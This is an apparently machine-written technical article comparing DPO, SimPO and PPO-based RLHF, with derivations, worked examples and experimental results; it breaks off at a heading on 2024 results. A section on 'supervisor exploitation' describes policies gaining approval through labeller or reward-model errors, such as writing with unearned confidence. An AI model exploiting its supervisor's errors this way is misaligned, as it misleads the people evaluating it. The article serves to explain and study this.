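# DPO and SimPO compared with online PPO-based RLHF

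## Preference pairs, reward models and PPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), SimPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are ways of adjusting a language model after its main training, using judgments about which of two answers to a prompt is better. In the classic form of RLHF, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgments. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the language model towards answers that score well. DPO, from 2023, and SimPO, from 2024, skip both the reward model and the new answers, and train the language model directly on answers that people or AI systems have already compared.

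DPO is simpler than PPO and takes less compute, but researchers disagree about how much it lowers the quality of the model's answers. People and AI systems that compare answers also sometimes prefer the worse one, and a model trained on their preferences can learn to reproduce whatever misled them. This may happen more readily with one method than with the other.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, still under revision in November 2026) divides this later phase of training into three parts. Instruction fine-tuning teaches the model the form of a helpful answer. Preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, DPO and SimPO, trains the model on style and on preferences that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. RLHF was most of the field in early 2023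 and is now one component of it.

### From demonstrations to preference pairs

Given a prompt and the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, which researchers call a policy. Every method below raises the probability of some answers and lowers that of others.

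RLHF usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers. The best-known example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built from GPT-3 at OpenAI and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers and used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning.

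Demonstrations are expensive, though, and people can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write a good one. So the labellers also ranked between four and nine model-written answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Every answer appears in eight of those pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they kept the pairs from each prompt in one batch.

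A pair records an order and nothing else. A labeller who barely prefers the first answer and a labeller who finds the second one useless leave the same mark. To get from orders to scores, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

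$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, the probability that A is preferred is 50%. If A scores 0.85 higher, it is about 70%, and if A scores 2 higher, about 88%. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. The formula also treats disagreement between labellers as chance. If seven labellers in ten firmly prefer A and three firmly prefer B, the fitted gap in scores is 0.85, the same as if each of the ten had a 70% chance of choosing A.

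### PPO-based RLHF step by step

The reward model comes first. Ouyang and colleagues took a language model after supervised fine-tuning, removed the final layer, which produces token probabilities, and trained the network to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the labeller's actual choice:

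$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* is the chosen answer, *y_l* is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between their scores into a probability. The loss on a pair is 0.36 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 0.85 higher than the rejected one, and 1.21 if it scores it 0.85 lower. Because the scores have no natural zero, the team then shifted them so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

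The policy now has to find answers with high scores, but within limits. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference policy's, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging it. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers on which it trained, and without the charge the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

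A PPO run repeats a cycle in which the policy samples an answer to each prompt in a batch and the reward model scores each finished answer. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, with no human labels, so labellers had no part in a training run once the reward model was ready.

The program then computes the KL penalty from the sampled answer. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy, multiplies by β, and subtracts the result from the score. Suppose β is 0.1, the score is 2.0, and the policy is 150 times as likely as the reference policy to write this answer. The logarithm of 150 is about 5, so the penalty is about 0.5 and the score drops to about 1.5. In practice the program splits the penalty across the tokens, which it can do because the logarithm of the answer's probability is the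 sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities.

Whether a reward of 1.5 is good depends on what the policy usually earns on that prompt. Another network, the value model, provides this baseline by predicting the reward still to come at each point in a partial answer. The advantage is the difference between the actual reward and the value model's prediction. A policy-gradient method such as PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. It has to learn from sampled answers because choosing a token is a discrete step, so gradients cannot be backpropagated from the reward through that step to the policy.

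The last step is the update, and PPO's own contribution lies here. Sampling is slow, so one would like to make several updates from each batch, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that doing this naively often produces destructively large changes. For each token they take the ratio ρ between its probability now and its probability when the answer was sampled, and maximise

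$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

where *A* is the advantage and ε is typically 0.2. A token with a positive advantage earns credit until its probability has risen by 20%, and nothing beyond that. A token with a negative advantage earns no further credit once its probability has fallen by 20%. Movement in the wrong direction still counts in full, because the formula takes the smaller of the two terms. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, the version with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39. That evidence comes from small control networks, several years before anyone trained a chatbot this way.

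Clipping restrains each update relative to the policy that generated the current batch. Many small updates can still move the policy far from the reference policy, and only the KL term penalizes that total distance.

PPO-based RLHF thus uses four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value model. Training updates only the policy and the value model. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) calls this the "Four-Model Bottleneck". Many methods developed since PPO-based RLHF have tried to remove at least one of these networks.

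Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops PPO's value model. RLHF usually gives a reward only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in DeepSeek's run, and uses the group's average score as the baseline. Each answer's advantage is its score minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all the answers in a group get the same score, their advantages are zero and the scores don't change the policy.

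GRPO keeps the rest of PPO, including the clipped ratio and the reference policy, but puts the KL term directly into the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the method of estimating advantages and the loss that uses them are separate design choices. GRPO later became widely used for training reasoning models, often with a program that checks answers in place of the reward model.

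### Three distinctions that are often run together

PPO-based RLHF and DPO differ in where the answers come from, how the reward is computed, and the form of the loss. Researchers can vary these separately, within limits, so comparing DPO with PPO is not the same as comparing offline with online training, although people often treat it that way.

Offline training uses a fixed set of answers collected beforehand, while online training uses answers that the current policy generates during the run. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places training methods on a scale between the two, based on how many updates pass before the model that generates the answers receives the latest weights. Training is fully online if that model receives them after every update, and offline if it never does. The paper also reports runs with gaps of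 5, 10 and 100 updates. Iterative DPO is further towards the offline end, since each round samples a new dataset from the latest policy and trains on all of it before the next round. In a footnote, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) calls such batched methods "only partially online".

The terms on-policy and off-policy describe whether the answers came from the current version of the model being trained. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from online and offline, which in reinforcement learning describe whether new data keeps arriving. A fixed dataset written by the starting model is offline, but its answers are on-policy at the first training step and become less so with each update.

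A standard PPO run generates new answers but collects no new human judgments. The reward model that scores those answers was trained on a fixed set of preference pairs, often the same set DPO would train on. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) stress this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, because it rules out the obvious explanation for any advantage of online training, which is that training online gives access to the true reward, as it does in most reinforcement learning.

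The reward itself can be explicit or implicit. An explicit reward comes from a separate network with a numerical output. An implicit reward comes from the policy's own probabilities. In DPO it is

$$\hat{r} = \beta \log \frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}$$

where p is the answer's probability under the policy and p_ref is its probability under the reference policy. An answer therefore scores highly if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference policy. SimPO also computes its reward from the policy's probabilities, but without a reference policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DPO therefore does not make reward modelling disappear. The policy has taken over the job.

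The two kinds of reward can behave differently even when trained the same way. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same six language models, with the same preference pairs and the same Bradley-Terry loss, and compared how often each ranked unseen pairs correctly. The implicit rewards did worse when the answers were paraphrased or translated. They did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were absent from the training data. Razin and colleagues argue, with support from theory and further experiments, that an implicit reward depends on the particular tokens of an answer, so raising it for one wording may not raise it for another with the same meaning.

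The remaining difference is the loss. A contrastive loss raises the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one, and can use answers from any source. A policy-gradient loss uses a single answer with its advantage, and the answer must come from the current policy or a very recent version of it. According to Lanchantin and colleagues, PPO and GRPO optimize the expected reward directly but with noisy estimates, while DPO's loss is less noisy but does not guarantee how much a lower loss will raise the reward. Tang and colleagues ran one contrastive loss, a relative of DPO's, on both fixed and freshly sampled answers, so that only the sampling differed. They left out PPO because it is not clear how to run it on fixed data.

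Online DPO combines DPO's contrastive loss with the online sampling and explicit reward model of PPO-based RLHF. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which the current policy writes several answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The best and worst answers become the chosen and rejected pair, and the policy trains on that pair with the DPO loss before the next round of sampling. The method therefore uses an explicit reward to label pairs for a loss that contains an implicit reward.

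| Method | Answers come from | Reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-based RLHF | the current policy, throughout the run | explicit | policy gradient |
| DPO | a fixed dataset | implicit, relative to the reference policy | contrastive |
| SimPO | a fixed dataset | implicit, with no reference policy | contrastive |
| Iterative DPO | the latest policy, once per round | implicit in the loss; a person, AI judge or reward model labels each round | contrastive |
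| Online DPO | the current policy, at every step | implicit in the loss; a reward model or AI judge labels each pair | contrastive |

PPO differs from ordinary DPO in using fresh answers, a separate reward model and a policy gradient. If PPO does better in an experiment comparing the two, we can't tell from the result alone which of these differences caused the improvement. Comparing online DPO with ordinary DPO comes closer to isolating the effect of fresh answers, although online DPO usually adds a separate scorer too.

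### Supervisor exploitation and its two layers of error

The supervisor is the person, AI judge, or mixture of the two that supplies the labels. Supervisor exploitation happens when the policy gains approval through the supervisor's errors instead of by doing the task better. For example, a policy may learn to write with unearned confidence because labellers mistake confidence for accuracy. This does not require intent, because training raises the probability of whatever earned approval, including outputs that earned it through the supervisor's errors.

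In PPO-based RLHF, the reward signal can be wrong for two reasons. The supervisor may prefer the worse answer, or the reward model may misfit the supervisor and give a high score to an answer the supervisor would have rejected. Writers often use "reward hacking" for exploiting either error, but the remedies differ. More labels, or labels on the policy's newest answers, can correct a misfitting reward model but not the supervisor's consistent mistakes, which even a reward model that fits the supervisor perfectly would reproduce.

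InstructGPT gives a rough idea of how well reward models predict human preferences. Its training labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Its reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. A reward model therefore predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have. These figures don't measure how often the labellers were right, since labellers can agree because they share a misconception. They are also averages over ordinary answers, whereas PPO searches for answers with unusually high scores, and an answer can score highly because the reward model overrates it.

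The effect of a supervisor's mistakes also depends on whether they are random. Srivastava and Aggarwal write a noisy label as the true reward plus an error that averages to zero, and a biased label as the true reward plus a term that depends on the answer, such as a taste for length or agreement. Collecting more labels shrinks the random error in proportion to one over the square root of their number, but it does not shrink the bias, which consistently pushes the optimiser towards the answers it over-rewards.

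Attributing random error to human labellers and bias to AI judges seems too simple, because human labellers can also be biased. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from users of OpenAI's models, not from the labellers, who had to infer what those users wanted. The labellers were also instructed to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Any resulting bias towards helpful-sounding answers would not have averaged out with more labels collected under the same instructions.

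DPO and SimPO have no separate reward model, but they still take in the supervisor's mistakes through the preference pairs, and their implicit rewards can misfit the supervisor's judgments just as a separate network can. The labels are free of this misfit only when the supervisor judges each new answer directly, as in forms of online DPO where an AI judge compares every fresh pair. The policy still trains against the judge's own errors.

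## How DPO trains a model directly on preference pairs

PPO-based RLHF and DPO have the same objective, the reward minus the KL penalty. PPO approaches the optimal policy gradually by training on sampled answers. The optimal policy also has an exact formula, known before DPO, but it contains a sum over every possible answer, which is too large to compute. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula so that this sum cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. This gives a loss that can be computed from the policy, the reference policy and the preference pairs.

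### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Take a single prompt and treat the reward *r* as known. The formulas below concern one prompt at a time, so they leave it out and write π(*y*) for the probability of an answer *y*. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from the policy, so the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

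Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. Writing *r*/β as the logarithm of exp(*r*/β) then merges the two terms into one:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)} \right]$$

The denominator is the reference policy's probability for an answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products do not add up to one, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Dividing each of them by their sum, the partition function *Z*, makes them one:

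$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence of π from π*, minus log *Z*. Since *Z* does not depend on the policy, only the divergence needs to be minimised. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

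Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) gives 1.36, 2.22 and 0.20, which add up to 3.78, so π* gives the answers probabilities of 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. With β at 0.1, the second answer would get more than 99.9%. Computing this sum for a real language model is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 answers of length 100 alone.

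The next step is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The second term is unknown, but it is the same for every answer to the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two scores, the term cancels:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \right)$$

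This equation predicts the supervisor's labels from the optimal policy. DPO puts the policy in training, π, in the place of π*, and adjusts its weights to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs from all prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[ \log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \right) \right]$$

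DPO uses the same loss that trains the reward model in PPO-based RLHF, but replaces the separate network's score with the implicit reward. Both answers in a preference pair are fixed text whose log-probabilities the model can compute, so DPO can train the model with ordinary backpropagation and without sampling.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that replacing a free-standing reward with a ratio of two policies doesn't restrict which preferences the method can represent. If two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Each family of such equivalent reward functions contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref), and DPO uses that one.

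### What the derivation assumes

The derivation shows that DPO and PPO-based RLHF have the same optimum if several conditions hold, but it does not guarantee that training with either method will reach that optimum.

The first step from labels to scores assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proved that DPO and PPO-based RLHF share an optimum even when this assumption is false, provided that some finite set of scores fits the labels best. Both methods then fit the same wrong model to the same labels, so the failure of the assumption is not in itself a reason to choose PPO over DPO.

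The reference policy must also have full support, meaning it gives every possible answer a probability above zero. Otherwise the ratio in the implicit reward would have a zero denominator. Language models formally meet this condition because their last layer gives every token some probability, but many answers are still so improbable that no one will ever sample them.

The remaining conditions are enough data and exact optimisation. The pairs must determine the probabilities of all the answers the policy might give, which no finite dataset does. If a prompt has three possible answers and the pairs compare only two of them, many policies fit the labels equally well because the labels don't constrain the third answer's probability. The derivation lets π be any distribution, whereas a real run adjusts the weights of one network for a limited number of steps.

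### The gradient and one worked pair

For a single pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat{r}(y_l) - \hat{r}(y_w)\big)\, \big[ \nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l) \big]$$

The bracketed term directs the update towards a higher probability for the chosen answer and a lower one for the rejected answer. The σ term is a weight between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5 for every pair because the policy and the reference policy are identical and all implicit rewards are zero. The weight is 0.95 if the rejected answer's implicit reward is 3 higher than the chosen answer's, and 0.05 if it is 3 lower. Most of the training effect therefore comes from pairs that the policy still orders wrongly.

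Rafailov and colleagues found the weight important in practice. They compared DPO with unlikelihood training, an older method that also raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, but without this weight. On a summarisation task, the model trained this way wrote strings of the word "when". Log-probabilities have no lower bound, so a method can wreck the model if it keeps pushing rejected answers down just as hard, whereas DPO pushes less as the policy separates the two answers. The drawback is that a mislabelled pair keeps a large weight for as long as the policy orders its two answers correctly.

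Suppose β is 0.1 and training changes the log-probabilities of one pair as follows:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference policy | −50 | −48 |
| Log-probability after training | −51 | −55 |
| Change | −1 | −7 |
| Implicit reward (0.1 × change) | −0.1 | −0.7 |

Before training, both implicit rewards are zero, the predicted chance of the correct label is 50%, and the loss is 0.693. After training, the chosen answer's reward is 0.6 higher than the rejected answer's, the predicted chance is 65%, and the loss is 0.438. The weight on the pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.35.

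The reference policy was about seven times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one. The trained policy is about 55 times as likely to write the chosen one, but the chosen answer has still lost 63% of its original probability. The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in log-probability, so it would also be 0.438 if the chosen answer had risen to −47 and the rejected one had fallen to −51. In the table's example, the probability that both answers lost has gone to answers outside the pair. Chosen answers can lose probability in real runs too. Lambert's *Lecture 6* shows a run with a small model, Olmo 1B, in which the gap in implicit rewards widened while the log-probability of the chosen answers drifted down.

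Widening the gap always lowers the DPO loss, however wide it already is, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this leads to overfitting. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, but the dataset holds a single label, which favours A. The Bradley-Terry model fits that label best with an infinite gap in scores, so the optimal DPO policy never writes B, whatever the value of β. A separate reward model tends to stop short of such extreme scores, which helps to keep a PPO-trained policy near the reference policy. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the gap a finite target by using a squared loss:

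$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \left( h - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right)^2 \right], \qquad h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

where τ plays the part of β. In the worked pair *h* is 6. With τ at 0.1 the target is 5, so IPO would narrow the gap slightly where DPO would go on widening it. The paper's evidence comes from toy problems with two to four possible answers, and *GAW-PO* (2026) notes that it gives no recipe for training language models. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out a cost of the single target: it is the same for an answer that is barely better and for one that is far better, so IPO exaggerates the first difference and mutes the second.

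### Running DPO in practice

Rafailov and colleagues describe a procedure in which developers sample two answers to each prompt from the reference policy, have people label which one they prefer, and then train the model on these pairs. Most developers would rather reuse an existing dataset. If the model that wrote the dataset's answers is available, it serves as the reference policy. If not, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and use that as the reference policy, so that the dataset's answers are not too improbable under it.

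The labels now come mostly from AI systems. According to Lambert, UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset with AI-generated labels, helped start the wide use of DPO, and most current DPO training relies on a strong model's judgments. Delta learning instead relies on a clear difference in quality between the two answers. Developers can take the chosen answer from a large model, such as Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a small model, such as Qwen3-0.6B, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. Lambert also reports that including some answers from the model being trained helps.

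Each training step needs the log-probabilities of both answers under the policy being trained and the reference policy. The reference policy never changes, so a program can compute its log-probabilities once, before the first update. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) did this in its experiments. Lambert says in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, that this halves peak memory. The policy being trained is then the only network in memory, compared with four networks in PPO-based RLHF.

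The two settings that matter most are β and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1, or 0.5 for summarisation, with 64 pairs per batch and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) still calls a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ the standard choices. Many runs use lower learning rates. For models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the DPO runs in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) used learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁷, after a search over β values from 0.01 to 0.3. The DPO paper appeared in May 2023, but Lambert recalls that popular models trained with DPO came only that autumn, once people had worked out which data to use and how surprisingly low the learning rate had to be.

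Values of β from different projects are not always on the same scale. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open family of models, divided each answer's log-ratio by its length in tokens and set β to 5. This is equivalent to an ordinary β of 0.1 for a 50-token answer and 0.01 for a 500-token answer. The paper used 150,000 to 260,000 training pairs and found that performance improved up to a point that depended on the task, then got worse with more training.

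A very small β can keep the policy close to the reference policy, contrary to the usual advice that a large β keeps it close and a small one lets it move away. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, showed that this happens because β also multiplies the gradient, so a very small value makes each update too weak to move the policy much. In runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent, the KL divergence from the reference policy was 0.54 per token at a β of 0.01 and 0.83 at 0.002, but it barely changed at the smallest value, 0.0005. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW partly hide the effect, which is strongest at values of β far below the standard 0.1.

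Kruzhilov also warns against comparing losses between runs with different values of β. The loss depends on β multiplied by the gap in log-ratios. A gap of 6 at β = 0.1 and a gap of 60 at β = 0.01 therefore both give a loss of 0.438, although the second policy has moved much further from the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues reported good results with almost no tuning, but later work suggests that this was partly luck. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of β and learning rate. They used an AI judge to compare the models' answers and converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. At 4 billion parameters, the best combination scored about 295 points above the worst, which means it would win about 84% of comparisons between the two. DPO improved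 on the model before preference training by 176 points, but the worst combinations left the model below where it had started.

Good settings also failed to carry over between model sizes or datasets. The combination that worked best at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst of the nine shared combinations at 4 billion. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best of nine combinations on one preference dataset was the worst of nine on another. The loss on held-out pairs was little help in choosing settings, since its rank correlation with downstream test scores was between 0.10 and 0.18. Mahadik and colleagues ran each combination only once, so chance may account for some of these reversals. Even so, comparing DPO with another method using one untuned DPO setting gives only weak evidence about which method is better.

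### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of the time.

The sentiment task was to continue the opening words of a film review so that the review was positive. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the team could measure each method's performance exactly. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and ranked them with the classifier, which gave six pairs per opening. Over 22 runs with different methods and settings, they recorded the average true reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy every 100 steps. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence.

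DPO even beat a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores. That version did not use a learned reward model, which could have misfit the labels, so its shortfall must have come from the optimisation. It had the same objective as DPO and better information, so in principle it could have done at least as well. The result is good evidence that DPO is easier to optimise, but weaker evidence about what PPO can achieve with more effort, even though the team had tuned PPO's settings and normalised its rewards.

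For summarisation, the team used Reddit posts, human preference pairs from an earlier project, and a fine-tuned version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. It preferred DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, both at a sampling temperature (which controls randomness) of zero. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate fell to that of the untuned GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. On news articles, which neither model had seen in preference training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

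The team also asked people to compare the two models. They preferred DPO in 58% of 272 judgments, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. GPT-4's instructions mattered as much as the choice of method. In the same comparison, GPT-4 preferred DPO 47% of the time when asked which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when also asked to consider conciseness. The team used the second wording for its main results because it generally produced judgments closer to people's. DPO therefore has a modest lead on this task, though according to Lambert several later comparisons put PPO and similar methods slightly ahead.

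The dialogue experiment had no working PPO baseline. It used Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in a chosen and a rejected reply, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available model that others had trained with PPO on the same data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia. As a rough substitute for PPO, they sampled 128 replies to each prompt and kept the one a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this procedure, which took much more computation, and was the only computationally efficient method whose replies GPT-4 rated above the dataset's chosen ones. DPO's win rate fell slightly late in training, and the team asked whether this was due to over-optimisation.

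In one published example from this experiment, the dataset label and the GPT-4 judge were both wrong. The prompt was "what is 7 plus 2", and the chosen reply in the dataset was 11. The DPO model answered nine, then described an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 preferred the 11 and called it accurate.

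## How SimPO removes the reference model

DPO's implicit reward needs the reference policy as a baseline. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO; Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) instead scores an answer by the average log-probability that the policy itself assigns to the answer's tokens, so it needs no reference model. SimPO also adds a target margin, a fixed amount by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected one's. It otherwise works like DPO.

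### The average log-probability as the reward

One argument for SimPO is efficiency. In tests by Meng and colleagues on eight H100 GPUs, it used about 20% less time and 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation. The memory saving disappears if the DPO implementation computes its reference log-probabilities before training starts.

The SimPO paper's main argument for removing the reference model is that DPO's loss compares the policy with the reference policy, while the finished model generates text from its own probabilities alone. If training has raised the chosen answer's probability enough relative to the rejected answer's, the DPO loss on that pair is low, even when the rejected answer is still more probable. After DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half the pairs in the UltraFeedback training set.

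Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction and give an example. Suppose the chosen answer's log-probability is 3 below the rejected answer's under the reference policy, and training has narrowed the gap to 1. With β at 1, DPO computes a margin of 2 in favor of the chosen answer, so the weight on the pair drops to 0.12 even though the rejected answer is still 2.7 times as likely. A loss without the reference policy would give the pair a weight of 0.73.

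A better reference policy only partly solves the problem. When Yuan and colleagues used a Llama 3 model already trained with SimPO as the reference, it still ranked the rejected answer higher in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs. Their method, HyPO, uses the reference policy where it ranks the pair correctly and treats it as neutral elsewhere. HyPO achieved an average relative gain of 41% over DPO on chat benchmarks, so fixing the mismatch may not require dropping the reference.

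The 50% figure is also weak evidence against DPO. The optimal RLHF policy depends on the reference probabilities as well as the rewards, so a good answer in unusual wording can correctly remain less probable than a bad answer in common wording. Chat models also usually sample their tokens instead of searching for the answer with the highest average log-probability. The mismatch is a reason to try SimPO, but the decision to use it should depend on its results.

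Why the average and not the sum? Every extra token lowers the log-probability of an answer, so the sum penalises length. If the chosen answer is the longer one, training on sums has to inflate its probability just to make up for the extra tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens, written |*y*|, removes this handicap:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y)$$

Unlike in DPO, β here only sets the scale of the reward.

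### The target margin and a worked pair

The loss has the same form as DPO's, with the new reward and a margin γ subtracted from the gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[ \log \sigma\!\left( \frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l) - \gamma \right) \right]$$

The trained policy in the worked DPO example gave the chosen answer a log-probability of −51 and the rejected one −55. Suppose the answers are 100 and 80 tokens long, β is 2 and γ is 0.5:

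| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 100 | 80 |
| Log-probability | −51 | −55 |
| Average per token | −0.51 | −0.6875 |
| Reward (2 × average) | −1.02 | −1.375 |

The averages correspond to typical token probabilities of about 60% and 50%. The reward gap is 0.355, which falls 0.145 short of the margin, so the loss is 0.768. Without a margin it would be 0.531. SimPO's weight on the pair is 0.54, whereas DPO's had already fallen to 0.35.

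If the chosen answer stayed where it is, the rejected one would have to fall to −60.8 for the gap to reach the margin. Training would continue past that point, because the loss would still be 0.693 and a wider gap would lower it further. The margin strengthens the pressure to widen the gap and makes it last longer.

Meng and colleagues borrowed the margin from work on classifiers, where a wider gap between two classes often helps on unseen data. In their tests, increasing the margin γ kept improving the policy's ranking of held-out pairs, but the quality of its answers improved at first and then declined. The average log-probability of chosen answers also fell as γ increased.

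SimPO also averages the gradient over the tokens of each answer, whereas DPO sums it. Long answers therefore dominate DPO's updates, which is one suspected reason that DPO tends to make a model's answers longer.

### The results of 2024

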